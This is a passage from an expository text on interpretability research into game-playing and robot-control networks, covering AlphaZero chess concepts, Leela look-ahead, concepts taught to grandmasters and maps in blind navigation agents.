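Training lasted a million steps, and many concepts started becoming readable after about 32,000. A second training run gave very similar results, so the concepts don't seem to depend on one network's random starting weights.

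### Learning what a queen is worth

Beginners learn that a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop about three, a rook five and a queen nine. To see whether AlphaZero had arrived at something similar, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value estimate v from the difference between the two players' numbers of each piece:

v ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

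For example, if one player has an extra rook and the pieces are otherwise equal, only w₄ and b affect the prediction. The researchers fitted the weights separately at each stage of training. After 128,000 steps, the weights had moved close to the conventional piece values, although AlphaZero was never given these values.

They then did the same with six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material began to predict the value estimate after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did so from about 32,000. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method links the concepts to one of the network's outputs, but the link is still only a correlation.

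Kramnik came to similar conclusions by watching AlphaZero play. He looked at 100 games from each of three matches between earlier and later versions, before seeing most of the other results. The version with 16,000 steps of training often evaluated material poorly in complicated exchanges, while the one with 32,000 evaluated it well. By 64,000 steps, the main improvement was in king safety, and by 128,000 AlphaZero was better at evaluating which attacks would succeed. Kramnik judged the games without Stockfish's formulas, so his account helps support the order in which the concepts seemed to appear.

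Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win a piece, before slower positional play. To test this, the researchers had successive versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version trained for 64,000 steps beat the 32,000-step version in 82.3% of games from sharp openings and 76.6% from quiet ones. The 128,000-step version beat the 64,000-step version in 53.7% and 37.8%, respectively. But quiet openings led to more draws. When the researchers allowed for this by estimating the difference in playing strength, the gap between the two kinds of opening was small, so the test adds only a little support for Kramnik's impression.

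Even if AlphaZero ended up with many of the same concepts as people, its opening play developed differently. In the earliest recorded human games, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular later. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down.

Separate training runs also settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred the more traditional reply. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the two replies, so networks with similar concepts could reasonably choose either.

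### What another engine's formulas can reveal

A probe for Stockfish's "threats" tests both whether the network detects threats and whether it weighs them as Stockfish's programmers did. A low score could mean that the network doesn't detect them, or only that it weighs them differently. More specific concepts avoid this problem. For example, the probes did well on "can capture the opponent's queen", but less well on threats in general.

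The r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score shows that AlphaZero's activations contain a judgement similar to Stockfish's, but not that the network reached it by adding up Stockfish's terms. That score estimates who is winning, and AlphaZero's network is trained to predict who will win. Two good estimates would often agree even if they were based on different concepts.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's predicted total score differed most from Stockfish's actual score. In all 12 of those where the prediction was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such threats because its search automatically continues through exchanges of pieces. AlphaZero's search doesn't do this, so its network needs to account for the capture when it evaluates the position.

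McGrath and colleagues didn't test whether changing a concept inside the network changed its moves, and they point out that chess makes such tests difficult. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to where it can't be captured would put the king in check. A researcher therefore can't change whether the queen can be captured without also changing whether the king is in check. Changing the activations instead risks creating the unfamiliar combinations described earlier.

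### Hex: carrying a concept and acting on it

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Pieces never move once placed, and each player tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides.

Hex players teach beginners to recognise certain patterns. The simplest is the bridge, where two pieces don't touch but have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Lovering and colleagues tested seven useful patterns like this, along with two kinds of cell that a player should leave empty because filling them achieves nothing.

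Researchers trained probes to tell Hex boards with a pattern from similar boards without it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. For most patterns, the probes did better on the real boards.

The layer that represented a pattern best depended on the pattern's use to the player at that moment. Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when completing it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it was useful but not yet connected to the sides of the board. The researchers suggest that the network needs more layers to check for a connection across the whole board, or that a pattern that determines the next move is naturally represented closer to the output. They didn't test either explanation.

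The tests of play used boards where the program would lose unless it responded correctly. For example, if the opponent attacked a bridge, the program had to fill the other cell immediately. By the end of training, it could use all seven useful patterns to win.

The program usually began to pass these tests before the probes improved. This makes sense because the search can find the right reply by trying moves, even if the network doesn't recognise the pattern. Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search found. So a program can act as if it has a concept while its network has barely begun to represent it.

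Even at the end of training, the program filled useless, or "dead", cells in 25% of the tests designed to check for this. Dead cells were also harder to detect with the probes, so the network may not represent them well. But the program's reward doesn't depend on how quickly it wins, so it might recognize a dead cell and still fill it when it is going to win anyway. In one winning position that the researchers played out 100 times, it took more moves than necessary in 49.

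Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the program could have passed the tests for useful patterns by following the single rule of stopping the opponent from completing a chain. Its success varied somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the patterns themselves mattered. But the researchers didn't alter the network's representation of a pattern to see whether the program then played worse.

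### How a Go network reads a ladder

An investigation of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program based on an earlier version of AlphaZero, did change the activations. In Go, players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with only one such point. The defender adds a stone there, so the group now has two empty points next to it, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge and the attacker captures it. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape.

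A Go player can look along the ladder's path to see whether there is a breaker. The researcher wanted to know how the network did this without the search, and made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a breaker. The typical probability the network gave to the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

The network has 40 layers of 256 channels. The researcher ran it on a board without a breaker and replaced some of its activations with those from a matching board that had one, a technique called activation patching. Replacing one channel across the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect, measured on the logarithm of the probability, which is enough to lower the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. This changed only 1,805 of the network's roughly 3.7 million activations.

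Information can travel only two points across the board in each layer, so a distant ladder breaker can affect the ladder move only after several layers. In one example, this took at least four layers, and the channel began to respond strongly at around the fourth. The network therefore seems to detect the breaker almost as soon as its design allows.

However, this channel doesn't represent the whole concept of a ladder. When the researcher moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed. It may respond to something simpler, such as a defending stone further along the diagonal. Ladders can run in four directions, and the network appears to have a separate channel for each, whereas a Go player can apply one concept to all four.

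How the channel gets its information is also much harder to describe. The researcher found 154 channels in the first four layers that help to produce it, but together they accounted for only about 40% of its effect. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that had already run an unusually short or long distance, so it doesn't seem to have learned a procedure that works for every ladder.

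Stronger Go programs also have surprising gaps. KataGo can beat any human player, but it has lost large ring-shaped groups to opponents trained to exploit it. A person could check whether such a group is in danger by counting the empty points next to it. One hypothesis is that the network passes information around the ring and counts the same safe space more than once, but the Leela Zero experiments didn't test this.

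### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers can use chess puzzles to test for something closer to a plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, another program based on AlphaZero's design. Even without search, its network is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

This network is a transformer, a design better known from language models. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which copy information between these lists. For each board position, every head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Each weight determines how much information one square receives from the other.

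Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They removed puzzles that the full network got wrong and puzzles that a weaker version of it could solve, since the latter might not require looking ahead. About 22,500 remained.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because it has found the rook move, information about the rook move should be somewhere in its activations. The researchers suspected that it would be in the activations for h4, where the rook will land.

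To test this, they made a small change to the board that affected the full network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the full network on the original board, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land, and in late layers it was g6, where the knight would land.

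The same pattern held across the puzzles. In one middle layer, replacing the activations of the square where the player's second move would land typically reduced the chances of the winning first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Squares with no special role mattered much less, and even the most influential of them in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

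### Carrying information back to the first move

One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, stood out. It often copied information from the landing square of the player's second move to the landing square of the first. In the example, this was from h4 to g6. The researchers set the attention weight linking these two squares to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the winning move's chances by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting those other weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

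The researchers also found heads whose attention followed the way a piece moves, 22 for the knight, 27 for the bishop and 29 for the rook. If the player's second move would be with a rook, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where it would land. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, blocking the heads for the piece that would move had at least the same effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A chess player would easily recognise what these heads track, although some probably have other functions as well.

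Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the second piece would land, given the landing square of the first move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But they didn't work out the algorithm the way researchers partly did for Sokoban.

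*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Probes still predicted the landing square of the player's fourth move better than chance, but not well. Cruz also looked at positions with two good continuations. Disrupting the later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers both.

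The mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The reply landed on that square in 83% of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues kept, compared with 47% before filtering. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, Cruz found no single head that mattered much.

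Cruz concedes that the results can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The dependence on particular patterns is evidence against a general procedure for looking ahead, which should work wherever the pieces land. But the head also appears to respond to the same pattern later in a sequence, which would be surprising if the network had only memorised how combinations commonly begin.

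### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that the network failed to solve. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which moves the network would have chosen on these puzzles if it had stopped early. They passed each layer's activations directly to the final part of the network, which turns them into move probabilities, disabling the layers in between. In many cases, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the complete network chose another move.

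They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments. The square of the player's second move still mattered, the head in layer 12 still carried information back from it, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's value estimate was also higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. So the network contained much of the information needed to find the winning move, even when it played the wrong one.

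Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favoured safe play too strongly. They used four of Stockfish 8's formulas, including one for the opponent's threats, to find directions in the activations that made the network's choices more or less cautious, then shifted the activations towards less caution.

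Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats near the end of the network's calculation worked best, solving 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped far less.

Unlike the AlphaZero probes, this experiment shows that changing something related to a human chess concept changes the network's moves. It is weaker evidence that caution had overridden a correct solution in each case. With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so there was no earlier solution to override. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so making the network bolder would help even if the researchers were wrong about why it had failed. They also tested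 only one network this way, and they acknowledge that Stockfish's formulas may not match how the network represents safety.

### How much of the play do these concepts explain?

None of these studies measured what share of a program's moves human concepts can explain. The Leela Zero channel accounts for 79.9% of one judgement on 50 pairs of artificial boards, a result that can't be extended to the rest of a game of Go. The look-ahead experiments used about 2.5% of the original puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The AlphaZero probes cover a much wider range of chess, but they measure how well the network's activations predict the values of Stockfish's formulas, without testing how well those formulas predict AlphaZero's moves.

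The test suggested earlier for Lillicrap and Kording's view would measure the share more directly. For chess, researchers could build a player that uses only named concepts and count how often it chooses the same move as the network, with neither using search. Agreement on a move like recapturing a queen would tell them little, because almost any player would make it. They could concentrate on positions where a weaker network chooses a different move, as Jenner and colleagues did with their puzzles.

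A low score could mean that the researchers combined the right concepts badly, or that the network relies on concepts that people don't yet have. The next section covers an attempt to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

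## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

McGrath and colleagues could look for king safety in AlphaZero because chess players had already named it and programmers had written a formula for it. Nobody can train a probe for an idea that people have never had, because there are no labelled examples of it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that only AlphaZero had and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters. They represent what humans know and what the machine knows as two overlapping circles, H and M. Probes for forks and pins test for concepts in the overlap, while Schut and colleagues wanted those in the part of M outside H. A revised version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

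Schut and colleagues suggest that one famous Go move came from knowledge that only the machine had. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of a game it went on to win. Schut and colleagues accept that superhuman play could also come from raw computing power or from new ways of reasoning with familiar concepts. Of these two, they count only new reasoning as superhuman knowledge.

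The circles also don't distinguish ideas outside H that a person could learn in an afternoon from ideas that no person could ever learn.

### Finding a concept without a name for it

Schut and colleagues started with chess positions likely to involve advanced ideas. To find them, they compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves.

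In each position, AlphaZero's search explores many lines, or sequences of moves and replies, and settles on one. The researchers compared this line with one it had rejected. They skipped pairs that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary. If AlphaZero chose a line because it increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, the activations along that line should contain more of it than those along the rejected line. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies this condition after every move t:

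v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. If the plan was to *prevent* something, the method reverses the inequality. Of all the lists of weights that satisfy the condition, it takes the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

Suppose a layer had only three activations:

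| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |
| After move 2 | (4, 2, 2) | (2, 3, 2) |

The weights (0, −1, −1) give the chosen line a score of −3 against −4 after the first move, and −4 against −5 after the second. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give it 1.5 against 0.5, and then 2 against 1. Both lists put the chosen line ahead by 1 each time, but the weights in (0.5, 0, 0) add up to 0.5 instead of 2, so the method prefers that list. (A list of zeros would satisfy the formula too, so the search also has to require a minimum gap, here 1.)

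The real layers have thousands of activations, 16,384 in one case, and a line has a limited number of moves. With so many weights and so few conditions, some list of weights will nearly always separate two lines, even if it means nothing. The researchers added conditions by including rejected lines that branch off later, but there were still far fewer conditions than weights, so a vector found this way is only a candidate concept.

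### Discarding most of the candidates

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they reasoned that knowledge should be useful to someone who acquires it. They therefore tested whether each candidate could be taught to a weaker player, in this case an earlier version of AlphaZero's own network:

1. They collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector v scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step.
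2. They picked the latest version of the network that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. They trained this student to copy AlphaZero's choices on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest.

Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than students trained on a concept's prototypes. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes helped a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

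The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and on positions from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of these directions:

novelty = error using k human directions − error using k AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. That removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates.

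This measures which positions people reach, which is not quite the same as which ideas they have. A grandmaster might understand a plan but never get to play it, because human opponents avoid the positions where it works. Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero itself relies on the vector; that would require an intervention.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles of some kind. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

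An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's result has a small discrepancy. The 2023 version gives a final score of 44%, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15, but the difference has little effect on the total.

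In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In the line that follows, White trades its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and gets the better game, though the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

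Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, which prepares to give up a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster also missed this idea, and later called the pawn advance "not natural". After training, the grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four. The players generally liked the ideas, calling some "clever" or "something new", but found the positions very complicated.

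It's hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but that would describe a lot of good chess, and they acknowledge that it may not capture the concept. They also measured how the concept's vector relates to those of known concepts, and found links with "space" and "recapture". So the component ideas are familiar, but when and how AlphaZero combines them seems new.

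### What the scores can support

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Given those rises, ties and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error can't be lower than about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is weaker evidence, though the gain is still unlikely to be pure luck.

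A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The players might have improved because they had learned the concepts, or because they had learned from a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions to look for quiet, strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. That may be true, but players who already look for unusual moves could still learn which ones AlphaZero tends to play.

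The researchers had dealt with this problem in the network experiments by training some student networks on random positions. They could have done the same with people by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. This comparison would have been useful because student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned from the prototypes was general chess.

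I think the study shows that very strong players can become better at predicting AlphaZero's choices after seeing a few of its solutions. It doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts the method had found. Asking the players to sort new puzzles by concept would have been a more direct test, since someone who has learned a concept should be able to recognise it. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend a larger one. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so the players can find out why it rejected those moves.

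### Do people need new words?

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for what they were learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts. (Kim also worked on the grandmaster study.) Chess players can discuss a game quickly because words like "fork" and "pin" save them from describing the pieces and squares every time. People can also combine a new word with old ones to ask for more of what it names, less of it, or the opposite.

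Hewitt and colleagues also question names that researchers already use. When OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label like "sentiment-M", to remind people that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has examined. Such a label would have been sensible in *CoinRun*, where the "coin" pattern also responded to a white square that showed the agent's speed.

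The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper claims that people can't understand AI without new words. Yet they accept that people may be able to describe any new concept using old words, though the description might be long and awkward. They reply that it would be tiresome to talk about buildings without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. A new word is also of little use to someone who hasn't learned what it refers to. They recognise this, and say that a new word works only for concepts just beyond what a person already understands.

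They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. To capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, they had it score its own responses and trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. It scored responses that were "extremely not" this word 3.2 on average. The printed example of the second kind is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe.

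So the word affects the model roughly as intended, even in a phrase that wasn't used in training. But the experiment didn't test whether a person had learned anything. The researchers read some responses and described the "good" ones in ordinary English, as effusive. To test learning, they could ask people to predict Gemma's scores for new responses before and after using the word.

### Will machines arrive at human concepts anyway?

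If capable learners tend to reach the same concepts, the machine may have few to teach that people don't already have. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. Researchers can measure this by giving a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the matching captions. For each item, they list its nearest neighbours in each model's activations and count how many appear on both lists.

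Later papers dispute how far the agreement goes. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the similarity scores for chance similarity, which can be greater in larger models. After the correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the networks still increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove that trend, depending on how researchers apply it across layers, and conclude that global convergence "remains open". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but sees no consensus on what they are converging to.

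Even strong agreement about which things are alike wouldn't settle whether people share a machine's concepts. Two players can agree that two chess positions are alike, one because both have weak kings and the other because both call for the same quiet queen move. Networks trained on photographs and text also learn from material that people made, so we should expect some resemblance to human thinking. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games, and the probes still found many human concepts in it. But the grandmasters initially missed three-quarters of its moves in the puzzles, which the researchers had selected for being unusual. Both results are consistent with people and AlphaZero sharing many concepts, but not all. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for models that predict the consequences of actions,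 which are closer to policies.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow as machines surpass people, because surpassing people means doing things they don't yet know how to do. But the gap needn't grow if machines are better only because they calculate further. Machines may also converge on concepts that people lack. Learning one would then at least be worth the effort, since it would apply to many networks.

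### Unfamiliar, or impossible to summarise?

A concept can be new to someone and still easy to teach. A chess beginner can learn what a fork is from one sentence and a couple of diagrams. But some of what a network has learned may have no short description, as Lillicrap and Kording argue for skill at Go. A person might never learn it, or might pick it up from thousands of examples, the way people learn to recognise faces without being able to say how.

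The grandmaster study can't distinguish these cases. Players improved after only four examples per concept, which suggests that something was easy to teach, at least to people with decades of experience. But they may have learned a general feel for AlphaZero's style. The five concepts on which players didn't improve may have no short description, or the final test may have had harder puzzles for them, or the players may have seen too few examples.

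The filters also don't ensure that people can summarise a concept. A neural network can learn things that have no short description, so a concept that people can't summarise might still pass the teaching test. The vectors are short in the sense that most of their weights are zero, but someone would still have to explain the activation that each remaining weight applies to.

A better experiment would use many strong club players instead of four champions, and give different groups 4, 40 or 400 examples of the same concept. A control group would study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players who did best would write down what they had learned, and the researchers would give these notes to people who hadn't seen the examples. If the readers improved on new puzzles, the concept would have a short description that people can use. If only the players with 400 examples improved and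 their notes helped nobody, learning the concept would look more like learning to recognise a face, which people can do but struggle to explain. If nobody improved, the concept might be beyond people, or the examples might have been a poor way to teach it.

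## Do concepts turn up in robot controllers and in much larger policies?

Chess and *CoinRun* both contain objects that people have names for, such as pawns and coins. People also have words for movement, such as "turn", "crouch" and "speed up", but most describe a whole body over a second or more. A walking robot's controller deals with single joints and hundredths of a second, so it's less obvious that its units would correspond to anything people have a word for.

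### Steering a robot through single units

In 2022, Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, looked for units linked to particular movements. They took the idea from neuroscientists, who had found that electrical stimulation of different parts of a primate's motor cortex produces different meaningful movements. Their method, policy dissection, leaves the trained weights alone:

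1. Let the robot run for five episodes. Record every unit's activation, along with measurements of the movement such as speed and turning rate.
2. Cut each recording into overlapping stretches of 64 time steps and calculate how strong each frequency is in each stretch.
3. For each measurement, pick the unit whose frequencies match it best.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to see whether raising the unit should raise or lower the measurement.
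5. While the robot runs, overwrite the unit's activation with a chosen value.

In the fourth step, the researchers calculate ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π, where p is the difference in phase between the two signals. If the signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, ρ is 0 and gives no direction. The value in the fifth step is ρ times a strength that the researchers usually found by trial and error.

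The third step always produces a unit, because some unit has to match best even if the network has none for turning. In a walking robot, many quantities also rise and fall with the stride, so a shared rhythm is weak evidence that a unit represents any one of them.

Li and colleagues tried overwriting units in a simulated car whose network had two hidden layers of 256 units, like the humanoid's. The car trained on 50 quiet roads without obstacles. They then put it on 20 unfamiliar ones with about three times as many other cars, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences could help by pressing keys that set the units for speed and sideways position:

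| Who drove | Reached destination | Collisions per run | Time steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Network, with a person setting units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Network, with a person steering when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

A few key presses were enough to get the car past situations it couldn't handle alone. But the person decided when to change course, so the result shows only that the units are useful controls. The network may not normally use them to represent turning. The comparison also included no randomly chosen units, so it can't show how much the frequency matching contributed.

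The method also worked on a four-legged robot that couldn't sense its surroundings. The robot covered a distance of 6.6 among obstacles on its own and 16.9 when a person set its network's units, close to the 18.6 of a robot trained to see and avoid obstacles. Cassie, a two-legged robot trained only to move forward, could crouch, jump and do a backflip in simulation. For the backflip, the researchers activated the units they had matched to height, pitch and knee force, and sometimes another to stop the robot from rolling sideways. The network probably had no concept of a backflip, since moving forward never requires one. The researchers supplied the concept and built the backflip from simpler movements that the network could control.

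### A simulated rodent

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) examined whole layers instead of single units. The simulated rodent had a camera on its head and a body with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. One network learned to jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and touch a ball twice, 0.8 seconds apart. It had to infer which task it was doing from the camera images.

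The researchers asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a virtual rodent, alluding to Jonas and Kording's question about a microprocessor. They thought neuroscience methods had worked poorly on the chip partly because they were developed for brains.

The network had a core with memory, followed by one to three "policy" layers that determined the movements. To find out what each part encoded, Merel and colleagues sorted the rodent's behaviour into 50 groups by a measurement such as joint speed. They averaged a layer's activations within each group, then checked whether groups with similar joint speeds also had similar activations. This method gives a layer an overall score for each kind of information, but it doesn't identify a feature that a person could name or change.

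Activations in the core typically changed over one to ten seconds and differed greatly between tasks. Those in the policy layers changed within a second and were more alike across tasks when the rodent made the same movement, such as running. So the core seems to keep track of the situation, while the policy layers handle movements shared by several tasks. Even near the output, the policy layers didn't strongly encode forces or the body's exact motion. Merel and colleagues conclude that the network mainly reflects behaviours, which is encouraging for attempts to find concepts such as running in a controller.

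The network's design probably encouraged this division. Training adjusted the core only to predict future reward, which depends heavily on the task, and the policy layers received input directly from the body's sensors. A network without these features might not show the same division.

### Maps in agents that cannot see

Grid cells in a rat's brain become active at regularly spaced places across a floor. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported similar units in a network trained to keep track of its position from its own movements. They then used the network in a navigating agent. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2022 that such units depend on the modeller's choices. Their networks usually learned to track position without developing grids, which appeared mainly when the researchers chose particular target outputs for training. Sorscher and colleagues replied that a mathematical theory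 already predicted which targets would produce grids.

The reply helps explain the results, but it doesn't show that learning to navigate inevitably produces grids. For someone looking for concepts, the dispute also matters less than it might seem, because the concept is "where I am" and a grid is only one way to store it.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, avoided the problem of target outputs by training agents only with rewards for approaching and reaching a goal. The agents had no camera or sense of touch and moved through simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the network received the goal's coordinates and the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point, but the agent could find walls only by colliding with them.

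In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its efficiency score, which compares its route with the shortest one, was 62.9%. A simple "bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it gets past, scored only 46%, even when the researchers told it the better way to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses, scored 83%.

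The blind agent also learned to follow walls, which requires it to detect collisions. It can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes. A linear probe on its memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy. The researchers compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is a fair baseline only if collisions make up about half the data. A second probe reached 96% using only ten of the 3,072 memory values. Collision is a concept anyone would recognise, but a probe can't show that these ten values make the agent turn along the wall.

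To test how far back the network's memory goes, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost always failed. Its performance improved as the limit rose to about 1,000 observations, over which it typically travelled 89 metres. Agents trained with a limit of 256 observations also fell short, which suggests that the failures were not only due to suddenly limiting a network that had learned with unlimited memory.

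The researchers then took the memory of an agent that had finished a journey and copied it into a second agent. The second agent did far better with this memory than without it, both on the same journey and on the journey in reverse. It often took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours. This is good evidence that the memory holds more than a list of past moves. Wijmans and colleagues call it a map because it allows behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They could also decode from it a fairly detailed plan of where the floor was clear. The map of the house is incomplete, since the agent tends to forget detours that didn't help it reach the goal.

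Variety in training mattered here too. An agent trained in one house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and didn't learn to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one.

### Robot models that take pictures and words

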